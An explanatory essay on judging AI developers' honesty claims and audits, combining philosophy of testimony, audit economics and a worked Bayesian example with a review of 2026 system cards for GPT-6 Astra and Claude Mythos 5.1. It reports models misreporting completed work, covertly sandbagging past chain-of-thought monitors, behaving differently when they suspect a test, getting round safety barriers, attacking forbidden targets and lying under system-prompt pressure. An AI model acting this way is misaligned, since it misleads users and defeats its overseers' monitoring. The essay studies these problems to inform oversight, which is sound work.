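# Developer assurances and independent audits as testimony about AI honesty

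## Why users must take someone's word for a model's honesty

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks, and people act on the answers. Users can check some answers themselves, but others concern matters that only a specialist could verify, or that only the model could have recorded, such as which files it opened while it worked. How much to believe such an answer depends partly on whether the model is honest. Few users can test that themselves, so they rely on other people's word. The model's developer publishes results of its own tests, and sometimes an auditor does too. An auditor, also called an evaluator in the AI industry, is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims.

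A model is honest if it does not assert what it takes to be false, and accurate if its assertions are true. An honest model can therefore be wrong, and a dishonest one can be right by luck.

Developers and auditors give users what philosophers call testimony, which is a statement offered to others as a reason to believe it. Philosophers have argued for decades about when testimony justifies belief, mostly with scientists and courtroom witnesses in mind. Economists who study financial auditing have worked on the related problem of how much an investor should rely on an auditor's signature. Together, the two literatures supply most of what a user needs to weigh an assurance, in which a developer or auditor states that a model is honest or safe and takes responsibility for that statement.

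### From a test result to a user's screen

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to compare each of forty supplier invoices with the ledger, and the model replies that it checked all forty and found two errors. The reply is dishonest if the model opened only twenty-five and can see this in the record of its own steps. If it opened all forty but overlooked a third error, it made an honest mistake. The bookkeeper sees the same reply in both cases, and opening forty invoices to find out which case it is would defeat the purpose of using the model.

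Some months earlier, a team at the developer gave the model several hundred such tasks, compared its closing messages with the logs of what it had done, and counted the false ones. An analyst turned the counts into a rate, and a manager judged the rate low enough for release. Someone wrote a paragraph about the test for the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, results and known faults. An auditor reran part of the test, or perhaps only read the developer's write-up, and published a short report. The person who buys software for the bookkeeper's firm skimmed one of these documents and told the staff that the model had done well on honesty.

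That is a chain of testimony, a series of reports in which each reporter relies on the one before. The bookkeeper is several people removed from anyone who saw a log, and the assurance can go wrong at any step. A dishonest model may pass the test, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better during the test. The people who write the reports may slant them. And the model that answers the bookkeeper may differ from the one the team tested, because the developer has altered it or a reseller has substituted a cheaper one without saying so.

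Users cannot learn whether a model is honest by asking it, because a dishonest model would claim to be honest just as readily as an honest one would. They still have to rely on the word of developers and auditors.

### Believing because someone else has the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, thought that it is often reasonable to believe something on someone else's word, and that people who refuse to do so end up with worse beliefs. He starts with things he believes without having the evidence himself: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular harmless-sounding kind, and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. In each case, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe some proposition. B's reasons tend to show that A has carried out the necessary inquiry and knows the subject.

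Hardwig gives two arguments that such reasons are not evidence for the proposition itself. First, the case for the proposition gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it, because that evidence already existed. Second, a chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere, and it is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig accepts that B can also ask another expert, C, whether A is any good, but points out that this makes B's reliance on experts longer and more refined rather than removing it.

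An AI auditor who reads the developer's write-up and finds it sensible is vouching for the developer. One who reruns the test and reads the logs has direct evidence, so users no longer depend on the developer's word alone. Both may call their work an "audit", so a user deciding how much to trust an audit has to find out what the auditor checked.

A developer's own staff rely on testimony too. Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors. Building the equipment for the experiment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No one person could have done it, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. The staff of an AI company are in much the same position when they publish a system card. The executive who signs off on the honesty results, and most of the people who contributed to the document,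 believe those results because colleagues reported them.

Hardwig concludes that a layman should normally defer to expert opinion where it exists. In what he calls an important exception, a layman may rationally refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is unwilling to admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig adds that these suspicions matter far more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and will find the bias.

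A developer sells the model whose honesty it reports on, so every system card comes from a party with an interest in the outcome. That does not make the cards false, but it removes the easy argument for deferring to them. Peer correction also works less well than it does in physics. A rival laboratory or university group can query a released model, but it normally cannot examine the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the training data or the developer's internal logs. An audit's access level is what the auditor may use, from ordinary queries up to the weights, the training data and the staff. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, adopts the view from earlier work that queries alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. It adds that deeper access is also insufficient if nobody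 can vouch that the files the auditor inspects are genuine.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

Hardwig described the layman's trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. Some philosophers of the time held that a hearer who knows nothing about a speaker may accept any intelligible statement by default, unless there is a stronger reason to doubt it. Goldman leaves that question open but says that what the hearer learns about the speaker can matter enormously either way. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with eyes closed while a person nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but he loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

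Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A user comparing a developer's assurance with a critic's doubts faces the same choice, and some of these kinds of evidence are much more useful than others.

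Arguments help the novice least. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which the novice can. Whether a low rate of false statements on a private set of test tasks supports a conclusion about invoices is a highly esoteric question. The novice can still watch how the argument goes. If one side keeps answering the other's objections and the other never does, Goldman takes that as evidence of greater expertise, though weak evidence, because practised debaters can give the same impression. This only works if the novice can see the reasoning, which a bare statement that a model passed does not provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that every audit report follow a standard structure and state the audit's scope, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasoning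 behind them.

Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A favourable conclusion should therefore persuade a reader less when it comes from a company-sponsored report. The gap alone does not prove that anyone biased a result, because companies may fund trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Goldman also stresses that interests can bias an expert's judgement without any lying, making even a sincere report less likely to be accurate. Evidence about interests is most useful when one expert has something to gain and the other does not. With AI models that contrast is often unclear, because the audited party pays for most third-party audits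 of algorithms, as *Who Audits Whom* notes.

Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because outsiders have little hope of seeing it. For example, researchers competing for funds might habitually overstate to outsiders how much their evidence proves. A fairly small community, including some employees of the developers, produces the methods for measuring honesty in language models. If its members are overconfident about what their tests can detect, a developer and a perfectly independent auditor will both be overconfident too.

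Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts, and he explains how a novice can use them without knowing the subject. A statement that only experts can check at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can check later (exoteric). In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to find out by looking up. Novices therefore have some reason to trust the next prediction of an expert who has repeatedly been right about things they could later check.

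A developer's track record is hard to use for judging honesty, because there is no point at which everyone can see whether a model was honest. A false statement comes to light when somebody happens to compare it with a log, and lies that nobody catches leave the developer's record looking clean. The record also concerns earlier models, since a new model has none when its system card appears. Users can sometimes learn whether the developer's past assurances held up after outsiders had time to probe them, and whether the developer or somebody else first reported the faults. Relying on track records has critics even in easier subjects. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little prospect of settling a disputed question for themselves, but doubts that novices who try to pick the right expert will reliably end up with a better justified judgement.

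### When the speaker is a company

Goldman treats a statement as one more piece of evidence, like a thermometer reading. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, holds that telling somebody something differs in kind from giving them evidence. The speaker freely takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and this gives the hearer a reason to believe it. The hearer believes the speaker, and has a right to complain if the statement proves false. Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's later book on the subject, gives the example of an acquaintance who mentions that the store closes early tonight. Graham changes his plans because he believes her.

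If an employee leaks a spreadsheet of honesty test results, its readers have evidence, arguably good evidence because nobody compiled it to persuade them. But they have no assurance, since the company has not told them anything. Readers of a system card see little of the underlying data, and much of what they get is the company's assurance that its summary is right.

If Moran is correct, the exact wording of an assurance matters because it determines what the company has taken responsibility for. A developer that says "The model is honest" takes responsibility for a broad claim about the model, while one that says "We found no evidence of deception in our tests" takes responsibility only for a claim about its tests, which could be true of a thoroughly deceptive model if the tests were poor. A hurried reader may mistake the narrow claim for the broad one. *Understanding that We're Getting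 Told*, a reply to Moran, amends his view by proposing that hearers need evidence to work out what a speaker has taken responsibility for, and with what authority, even if the telling itself is not evidence.

Lackey argues that groups make assertions of their own. On this view, a company can take responsibility for a statement even though a particular person wrote it. Sometimes a group's members act together, as when stranded tourists spell out a call for help in the sand. Far more often, a group speaks through a spokesperson. On Lackey's definition, a group asserts something in this way when a spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has authority over the topic, and speaks by virtue of that authority.

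A group can therefore assert something that none of its members believes or has even thought about. In Lackey's example, a spokesperson for the tobacco company Philip Morris is told to maintain that smoking is safe. A reporter asks about disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson replies that smoking does not cause it. Philip Morris has now asserted this, although nobody there has any evidence for it. An AI company can do the same without any bad intent. If a spokesperson with authority over safety questions says that a model does not mislead users about their medical test results, the company has asserted it, even if the honesty team tested the model only on invoices and computer code. Hardwig's requirement that someone at the end of the chain hold the evidence is then not met.

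Lackey also argues that spokespeople follow a different rule from ordinary speakers. People speaking for themselves ought to have grounds for what they say, while a spokesperson ought to say what best reflects the group's view, whatever he or she privately believes. Evident sincerity, which people use as a cue in everyday life, is therefore weak evidence about a model when it comes from a company's head of safety speaking in that role, because someone with private doubts would be expected to say the same thing.

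The account does settle who is responsible for a bad assurance. Lackey distinguishes a rogue spokesperson, who speaks outside the assigned topic or for private ends, from a bad one, who has the authority to speak but uses it carelessly. The company can disown what a rogue says, but it cannot disown what a bad spokesperson says and has to retract it. So if a system card overstates a result because its writers misread a chart, the company made the overstatement, whereas an engineer who praises the model from a personal social media account speaks only for themselves.

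Some versions of the assurance view count a statement as a group's testimony only if hearers take the group to have given its assurance. Lackey objects that a corporation called to give evidence in court has testified even if the jurors see its conflict of interest and discount every word. The objection seems right for AI companies too. Otherwise, a developer with a bad enough reputation could never mislead anyone by its statements, because no one would count as having been told anything. In a footnote, Lackey distinguishes what it is for a group to testify from how hearers come to know things from its testimony. The account of spokespeople covers only the first question, so a user who knows exactly who is responsible for an assurance still has to decide how far to believe it.

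### Finding a fault and reporting it

Investors have the same difficulty with company accounts, and the economics of auditing offers a way to quantify it. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is good, which describes the result an audit should have but not how it comes about.

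DeAngelo's version is more useful here because it separates skill from candour. Audit quality is zero if the auditor finds every fault but reports none, or would report any fault but finds none. The reference to the market also matters, because outsiders cannot watch an audit and must rely on an estimate of its quality that may be wrong.

DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better because a firm with many clients has more business to lose if it is caught covering up for one of them. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, found parts of this argument vague, especially the link between having much to lose and being likely to discover a breach. The fear of losing clients gives an auditor a motive to report a breach, but it does not by itself improve the auditor's tests. They proposed treating an auditor's credibility as the statistical power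 of its tests, which is the probability that a test detects a fault that exists. They described investors as starting with an estimate of the chance that the accounts contain a serious error, then revising it when they see the auditor's name. The revision follows Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

The same analysis works for AI models with three quantities. The miss rate is the chance that a dishonest model passes the tests. Reporting bias is the chance that a reporter gives a favourable report on a model that failed. The same-model probability is the chance that the model answering a user is the one the auditor examined. An audit of last year's accounts needs only the first two because the accounts stay the same, but a model can change after its audit.

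### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the quantities combine. None is an estimate for any real model or developer.

The bookkeeper begins with no idea whether the model is honest and puts the probability at 0.5. An honest model passes the developer's tests with probability 0.95; it fails now and then because the graders make mistakes. A dishonest model passes with probability 0.30, which is the miss rate. Suppose first that the reporter is perfectly faithful, so that a report of a pass means there was a pass. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the model is honest:

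(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.95 / 1.25 = 0.76

Now suppose the reporter has a bias of 0.2, meaning that one in five failed tests is still reported favourably. An honest model gets a favourable report if it passes, or if it fails and the reporter hides the failure, so the probability is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. For a dishonest model, the probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the bookkeeper knows about the bias and reads a favourable report, she should put the probability that the model is honest at 0.96 / 1.40, or about 0.69.

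Finally, another model may be answering. Suppose the probability of this is 0.1 and the bookkeeper knows nothing about any other model, so the starting figure of 0.5 applies to it. The result is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.67.

| What the bookkeeper takes into account | Chance of a favourable report, honest model | Chance of a favourable report, dishonest model | Belief that the answering model is honest |
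|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Tests with a miss rate of 0.30, faithful reporter | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Reporting bias of 0.2 as well | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Same-model probability of 0.9 as well | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

DeAngelo defines audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor finds a problem and reports it. If the tests catch a dishonest model with probability 0.70 and the reporter discloses a failure with probability 0.80, audit quality is 0.56. A dishonest model then has a 0.44 chance of receiving a favourable report.

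A favourable report cannot justify a degree of belief above 0.76. Such a report may follow either a pass or a failure that the reporter concealed. If the bookkeeper knew there had been a pass, the right degree of belief would be 0.76. If the bookkeeper knew there had been a failure, it would be 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.07. Not knowing which, the bookkeeper has to average the two, weighting each by how likely it is, and the result cannot exceed 0.76. With a bias of 0.2, about 89 per cent of favourable reports follow a real pass and 11 per cent a concealed failure, so the average is 0.69. Readers may trust the reporter more because of confident prose, a famous name on the cover or a signature from the chief executive, but even complete trust would only raise belief to 0.76. Raising it further requires more evidence. An auditor who also interviews staff or reads the training data has in effect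 carried out another test.

Bias makes only favourable reports less believable. In this example a reporter never describes a pass as a failure, so an unfavourable report can only follow a real failure, and belief in the model's honesty falls to 0.07 whether or not the reporter is biased. Even if a careful reader would discount a developer's good news, its admission that its model deceived testers therefore deserves about as much belief as the test behind it.

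In the example, removing the reporter's bias altogether raises belief from 0.69 to 0.76, while leaving the bias alone and cutting the miss rate to zero raises it to 0.83. With these numbers, the weak test lowers belief more than the reporter's bias does, though other numbers would reverse the order. If the reporter always publishes good news, belief stays at 0.5 however good the test was.

### When a second report helps

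Suppose a second auditor, with the same miss rate and bias as the first, runs separate tests on the same model and also publishes a favourable report. If the two auditors' errors are independent, each report is 0.96 / 0.44, or about 2.2 times, as likely for an honest model as for a dishonest one. Both reports together are about 4.8 times as likely, so the second raises belief in the model's honesty from 0.69 to 0.83. In this example, perfecting the first auditor's test would raise belief by the same amount.

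If the second auditor merely repeats the first one's conclusion, belief stays at 0.69. Goldman proves this in general form. When expert Y endorses a claim that expert X has already endorsed, Y's endorsement adds support only if Y is more likely to go along with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower goes along in both cases, so the endorsement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who repeats X's opinion only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, as long as the rate is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A dozen news stories and product pages that all draw on one system card are reflectors in this sense, so a reader learns no more about the model from all twelve than from one.

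In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the principle as a general truth, arguing that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. Coady's objection doesn't change the arithmetic for a pure repeater, who is as likely to repeat a source's false claim as a true one, so the two probabilities cancel. But it does raise the question of how common pure repeaters are. An organisation that endorses some developers' reports but not others, and chooses with any skill, is more likely to endorse a true assurance than a false one. Its endorsement therefore has some value by Goldman's own test, even if the organisation never ran an experiment.

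Many actual audits probably fall between a fresh test and a repetition. Suppose the second auditor does not test the model but sees the first auditor's raw results and decides separately what to publish, again with a bias of 0.2. A failure now stays hidden only if both auditors conceal it, which happens with probability 0.04, so belief rises to 0.74. The second auditor removes most of the effect of the first one's bias, but belief still cannot exceed 0.76 because the test itself is weak.

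Even separate tests may fail together. Auditors increasingly use AI models to do the auditing, and such an auditor may share an underlying model, the data that shaped its behaviour, tools, safety filters or hosting with the system it audits. *Who Audits Whom* calls what they share the substrate. When two systems share a substrate, a blind spot in one is likely to be a blind spot in the other, which the paper represents as a correlation between their misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two tests each miss a dishonest model 30 per cent of the time. Both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if their misses are independent, but 19.5 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.5. A reader who assumed independence would then underestimate the danger by more than half.

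## What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own models' honesty

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, begins by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A model is aligned if it does what its developer and users intend and stays within the limits they set. Alignment includes honesty, so the claim is partly about honesty.

The announcement gives little support for the words "the world's". OpenAI lists six alignment results but gives figures for a rival's models on only one, a test in which models operate a computer on tasks chosen to elicit harmful side effects. Astra caused such effects 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The only result directly about honesty, a count of misleading claims about the model's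 own abilities, compares Astra only with Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a narrower claim than the announcement: that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns this narrower claim, but a buyer who reads only the announcement sees the broader one.

### Replaying 54,218 tasks

The largest piece of evidence is a simulation based on real work. Researchers took 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, a coding agent. For each task, they kept the conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each generate a new version of that turn, including any commands. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. An automated monitor then graded each turn for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4.

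Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Astra also received fewer milder flags, including those for deception and for concealing uncertainty, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

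One weakness of the simulation as evidence about honesty is that the models sometimes suspected a test. Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. OpenAI checked whether this explained the improvement by excluding every task in which either model expressed suspicion, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags. The check is sensible, but it can't exclude cases in which a model noticed the test and did not write it down.

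The monitor also judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's. For Astra to be no better than Sol, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. A gap that large seems unlikely for file deletion, which leaves a trace whatever the model writes. It is more plausible when a model overstates how carefully it checked something, because the reasoning may hold the only sign that the model knew better. The simulation is therefore better evidence that Astra takes fewer drastic actions than that it tells fewer lies.

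OpenAI also tested for deception directly. In coding tasks chosen because they tend to draw out dishonesty, researchers counted final messages that misrepresented the work, for example by reporting an action the model had not completed or a check it had not made. Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In another test, the model needed a search tool that was not working, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. The coding test resembles the bookkeeper's case of the unopened invoices. Because OpenAI picked difficult tasks, the results show which model is better but not how often either would mislead a bookkeeper.

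| What OpenAI's researchers measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks with a flag at level 3 or above | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Simulated coding tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Misleading claims about the model's own abilities | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Attempts to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 0% | 5% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 19% | 64% |
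| Attacks on a forbidden target planted in a hacking test | 0% | 55.4% |

### Whether training removed the cause or the symptoms

Critics of the launch focused on the last row of the table. ExploitGym is a set of hacking problems in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym's hardest problems had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test around the same kind of problem, placing a second copy of the hidden text in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol tried to retrieve the second copy in more than half of its attempts at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

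The critics found the zero suspicious. Astra's misconduct fell to zero in the test that most resembled a publicised scandal, but only halved in the simulation of ordinary work. Training that penalises misconduct whenever a grader detects it could remove the model's inclination to cheat, or it might leave that inclination in place and teach the model to avoid the kinds of cheating that graders notice. Either kind of model would leave the planted target alone, because an attack on it is so easy to see.

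OpenAI partly addressed this when it revised the card on 9 September. It says it did not build training exercises to match the hacking test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they occur. It built the tests in the fourth and fifth rows after Astra's training ended, so the model cannot have been trained on them. OpenAI also cautions that a rate of zero does not prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

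The reply rebuts the simplest version of the criticism, that OpenAI trained Astra on the test itself. It doesn't address the possibility that Astra learned more generally what graders notice, which would carry over to new tests. To check for that, researchers need a situation in which the model believes it won't be caught, and they struggle to build one because Astra so often suspects a test. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra from outside the company, had the same difficulty. The halving in the simulation is more persuasive than the zeros because the simulation's tasks came from real work and made it less obvious to Astra when to behave well for an audience.

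### What OpenAI concedes about its own instruments

Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's monitors read these chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but the company reports that they have become less useful for this purpose. Astra writes less than Sol and more often omits information a monitor would need. It is also much better at controlling how it writes its reasoning when instructed to. Researchers tested this by telling models, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent.

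The most serious concession concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly from capability tests, and a model that can hide sandbagging could make itself look less capable than it is. OpenAI's researchers told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The researchers then added an instruction to avoid detection. A monitor that checked the chains of thought specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses, which also had access to the models' actions, did little better. The company concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would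 likely be unable to catch it reliably".

If the test in the bookkeeper's example missed 89 per cent of dishonest models instead of 30 per cent, a pass would raise belief in the model's honesty from 0.50 to only about 0.52, instead of 0.76.

These experiments measured what Astra can do when someone tells it to cheat, and they don't show that it cheats unasked. When OpenAI's researchers had Astra solve hard mathematics problems in secret during other work, a monitor that could see everything always caught it, which suggests that Astra cannot yet conceal long reasoning inside innocent text. However, when researchers ordered Astra to attack the planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, even though they hadn't asked it to hide anything. In some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning at all.

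OpenAI released the model anyway, citing its alignment tests, in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol. But several of those tests, including the simulation, rely on the written reasoning that OpenAI says has become less reliable. Some misconduct shows in actions alone, so the argument is not circular, but OpenAI's concession should lower a reader's confidence in the alignment results as well as in the monitoring.

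How much of this a reader learned depended on which document they read and when. OpenAI's separate *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, reports that flags halved in the simulation, with no qualification beside the result. In the revised card, the same paragraph ends with a sentence on how evaluation awareness limits the results. OpenAI logged its changes to the card openly, but someone who passed the launch-day version to a purchasing department would still have passed on a stronger assurance than OpenAI now gives.

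### How Anthropic tests for honesty

Anthropic had published its own *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two days before Astra's launch. The two are the same model with different safeguards, Fable for the general public and Mythos for vetted organisations. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

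That description rests on a test called MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Testers establish what the model believes on a question, then pressure it to say otherwise. The pressure comes from the user or from the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives the model before customers use it. The model counts as honest if it doesn't contradict its stated belief. MASK therefore measures honesty rather than accuracy, since a model with a false belief passes if it sticks to that belief.

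Mythos 5.1 held to its belief on about 85 per cent of 904 prompts, compared with about 91 per cent for its predecessor Mythos 5 and 95 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The margin of error for each figure is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts requesting false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but complied because it judged the request "low-harm".

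This is arguably closer to play-acting than to lying if everyone in the conversation knows about the instruction, but customers usually cannot see the system prompt. A firm that sells bookkeeping software could tell the model to assure customers that the software's figures are always up to date, even when they are not, and a model that decides for itself which falsehoods are harmless might comply.

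In another Anthropic test, researchers set coding tasks whose answers were already in the files, for instance in a newer version of the same software, and checked whether the model's final message told the user where the solution came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 did so less often and Opus 5 more often, but the sample was too small to establish that Mythos 5.1 was worse than Mythos 5.

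Anthropic's broadest test, an automated audit, gave the opposite impression. Two AI models ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, most of them containing many conversations. They scored it for deceiving users, leaving out important facts, claiming to have finished unfinished work and other faults. By these measures it was somewhat more honest than earlier Claude models. It falsely claimed to have finished work less often, and it misreported the contents of files less often.

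The results are compatible because the tests cover different conduct. MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure, while much of the audit concerns what it does unprompted. The bookkeeper has more reason to care about false claims that a task is finished, an area where Mythos 5.1 improved. But Anthropic lists gaps in the audit, including very long tasks, scenarios with several AI agents, and tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. It also found that Mythos 5.1, as an automated grader, marked bad transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another Claude had written them. The effect is tiny, but it is an example of the blind spots an AI auditor can share with a system it resembles.

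The card also includes evidence that outsiders could not easily have collected, from an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. The tool's descriptions of the model's activity at those words indicated that it was inventing the experiment. If the descriptions are right, the claim was a lie rather than a mistake. Anthropic found the same pattern elsewhere, as well as cases in which the model left out a warning it internally treated as important. Anthropic did not regard any of this as a sign of serious misalignment.

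An earlier figure looks much better, though it reached the public partly at second hand. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a digital agency's reading of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Later versions may not keep this improvement, since performance on MASK fell between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within three months.

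The two companies' honesty tests do not show whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is more honest. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on its own coding tasks, and Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with other Claude models on MASK and its own audit.

### Whether an admission makes the rest more believable

A reader has good grounds to believe that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK and that OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's sandbagging, because both companies sell the models they criticise in these cards. People seldom say things that harm their own interests unless they believe them, and courts sometimes accept second-hand statements for that reason.

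How much these admissions support a company's other claims depends on what a less candid company would have published. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid, disclosing every serious fault, or selective, admitting modest faults and concealing grave ones. Suppose also that a candid developer's card would contain an admission like these with probability 0.9, and a selective developer's with probability 0.6. (These numbers are again invented.) Finding the admission raises the probability that the developer is candid from 0.50 to 0.60. If a selective developer were just as likely to include it, the probability would stay at 0.50. The admission would still be believable, but it would not make the rest of the card more credible.

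An admission is the strongest evidence of candour when a developer that disclosed selectively would have wanted to hide it. The MASK result is weak evidence because Anthropic used the public set of questions, so any researcher with access to Fable 5.1 could have run them and announced the decline. OpenAI's sandbagging result is stronger evidence. Ordinary users see at most summaries of Astra's reasoning, so few outsiders could have discovered how badly the monitors did, and the finding undercuts the claim that OpenAI most wanted to make. But OpenAI also benefits from the admission, which makes Astra look capable and protects the company from a charge of concealment if something later goes wrong.

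Where a company places an admission also matters, since many readers stop early. OpenAI put undetected sandbagging in its card's opening overview, but the launch announcement mentions only that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. Anthropic put the MASK result in its opening summary and the 70.1 per cent well over a hundred pages into the card. An innocent explanation is that summaries report changes, and the 70.1 per cent was not clearly a change. But a user deciding whether to trust the model's account of its own work would probably have found the leaked-answers figure more useful than the MASK result.

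Readers cannot tell from a system card, however closely they read it, whether the developer has admitted some problems and left out others, because a selective card and a candid one may contain the same admissions. Ruling out selective disclosure requires evidence that the developer did not choose.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, tried to establish how much of a system card an outsider can verify. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They examined the documents and did not test the models.

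They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods, and others needed very large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer to customers. The results may well be correct, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for them, as Hardwig describes. The three companies were much alike in this respect. Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than the other two about how its models compare with competitors, and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. It also criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination, and for adding a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user.

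The analysis is most relevant to selective candour where it covers results that had got worse. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model's defences against malicious instructions hidden in a prompt had also weakened, and it handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card. The Simula researchers object that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and they call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows. At launch, Anthropic told the public that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. That statement summarised the company's automated assessment. It can be true even though the institute's narrower test shows a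 sharp decline, but someone who read only the announcement would not have known about the decline.

Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, so the habit is not unique to Anthropic. However, the researchers describe a problem of emphasis, which they could detect only because the companies had published the unwelcome results somewhere. Comparing published cards would not have revealed a fault that a developer had left out altogether.

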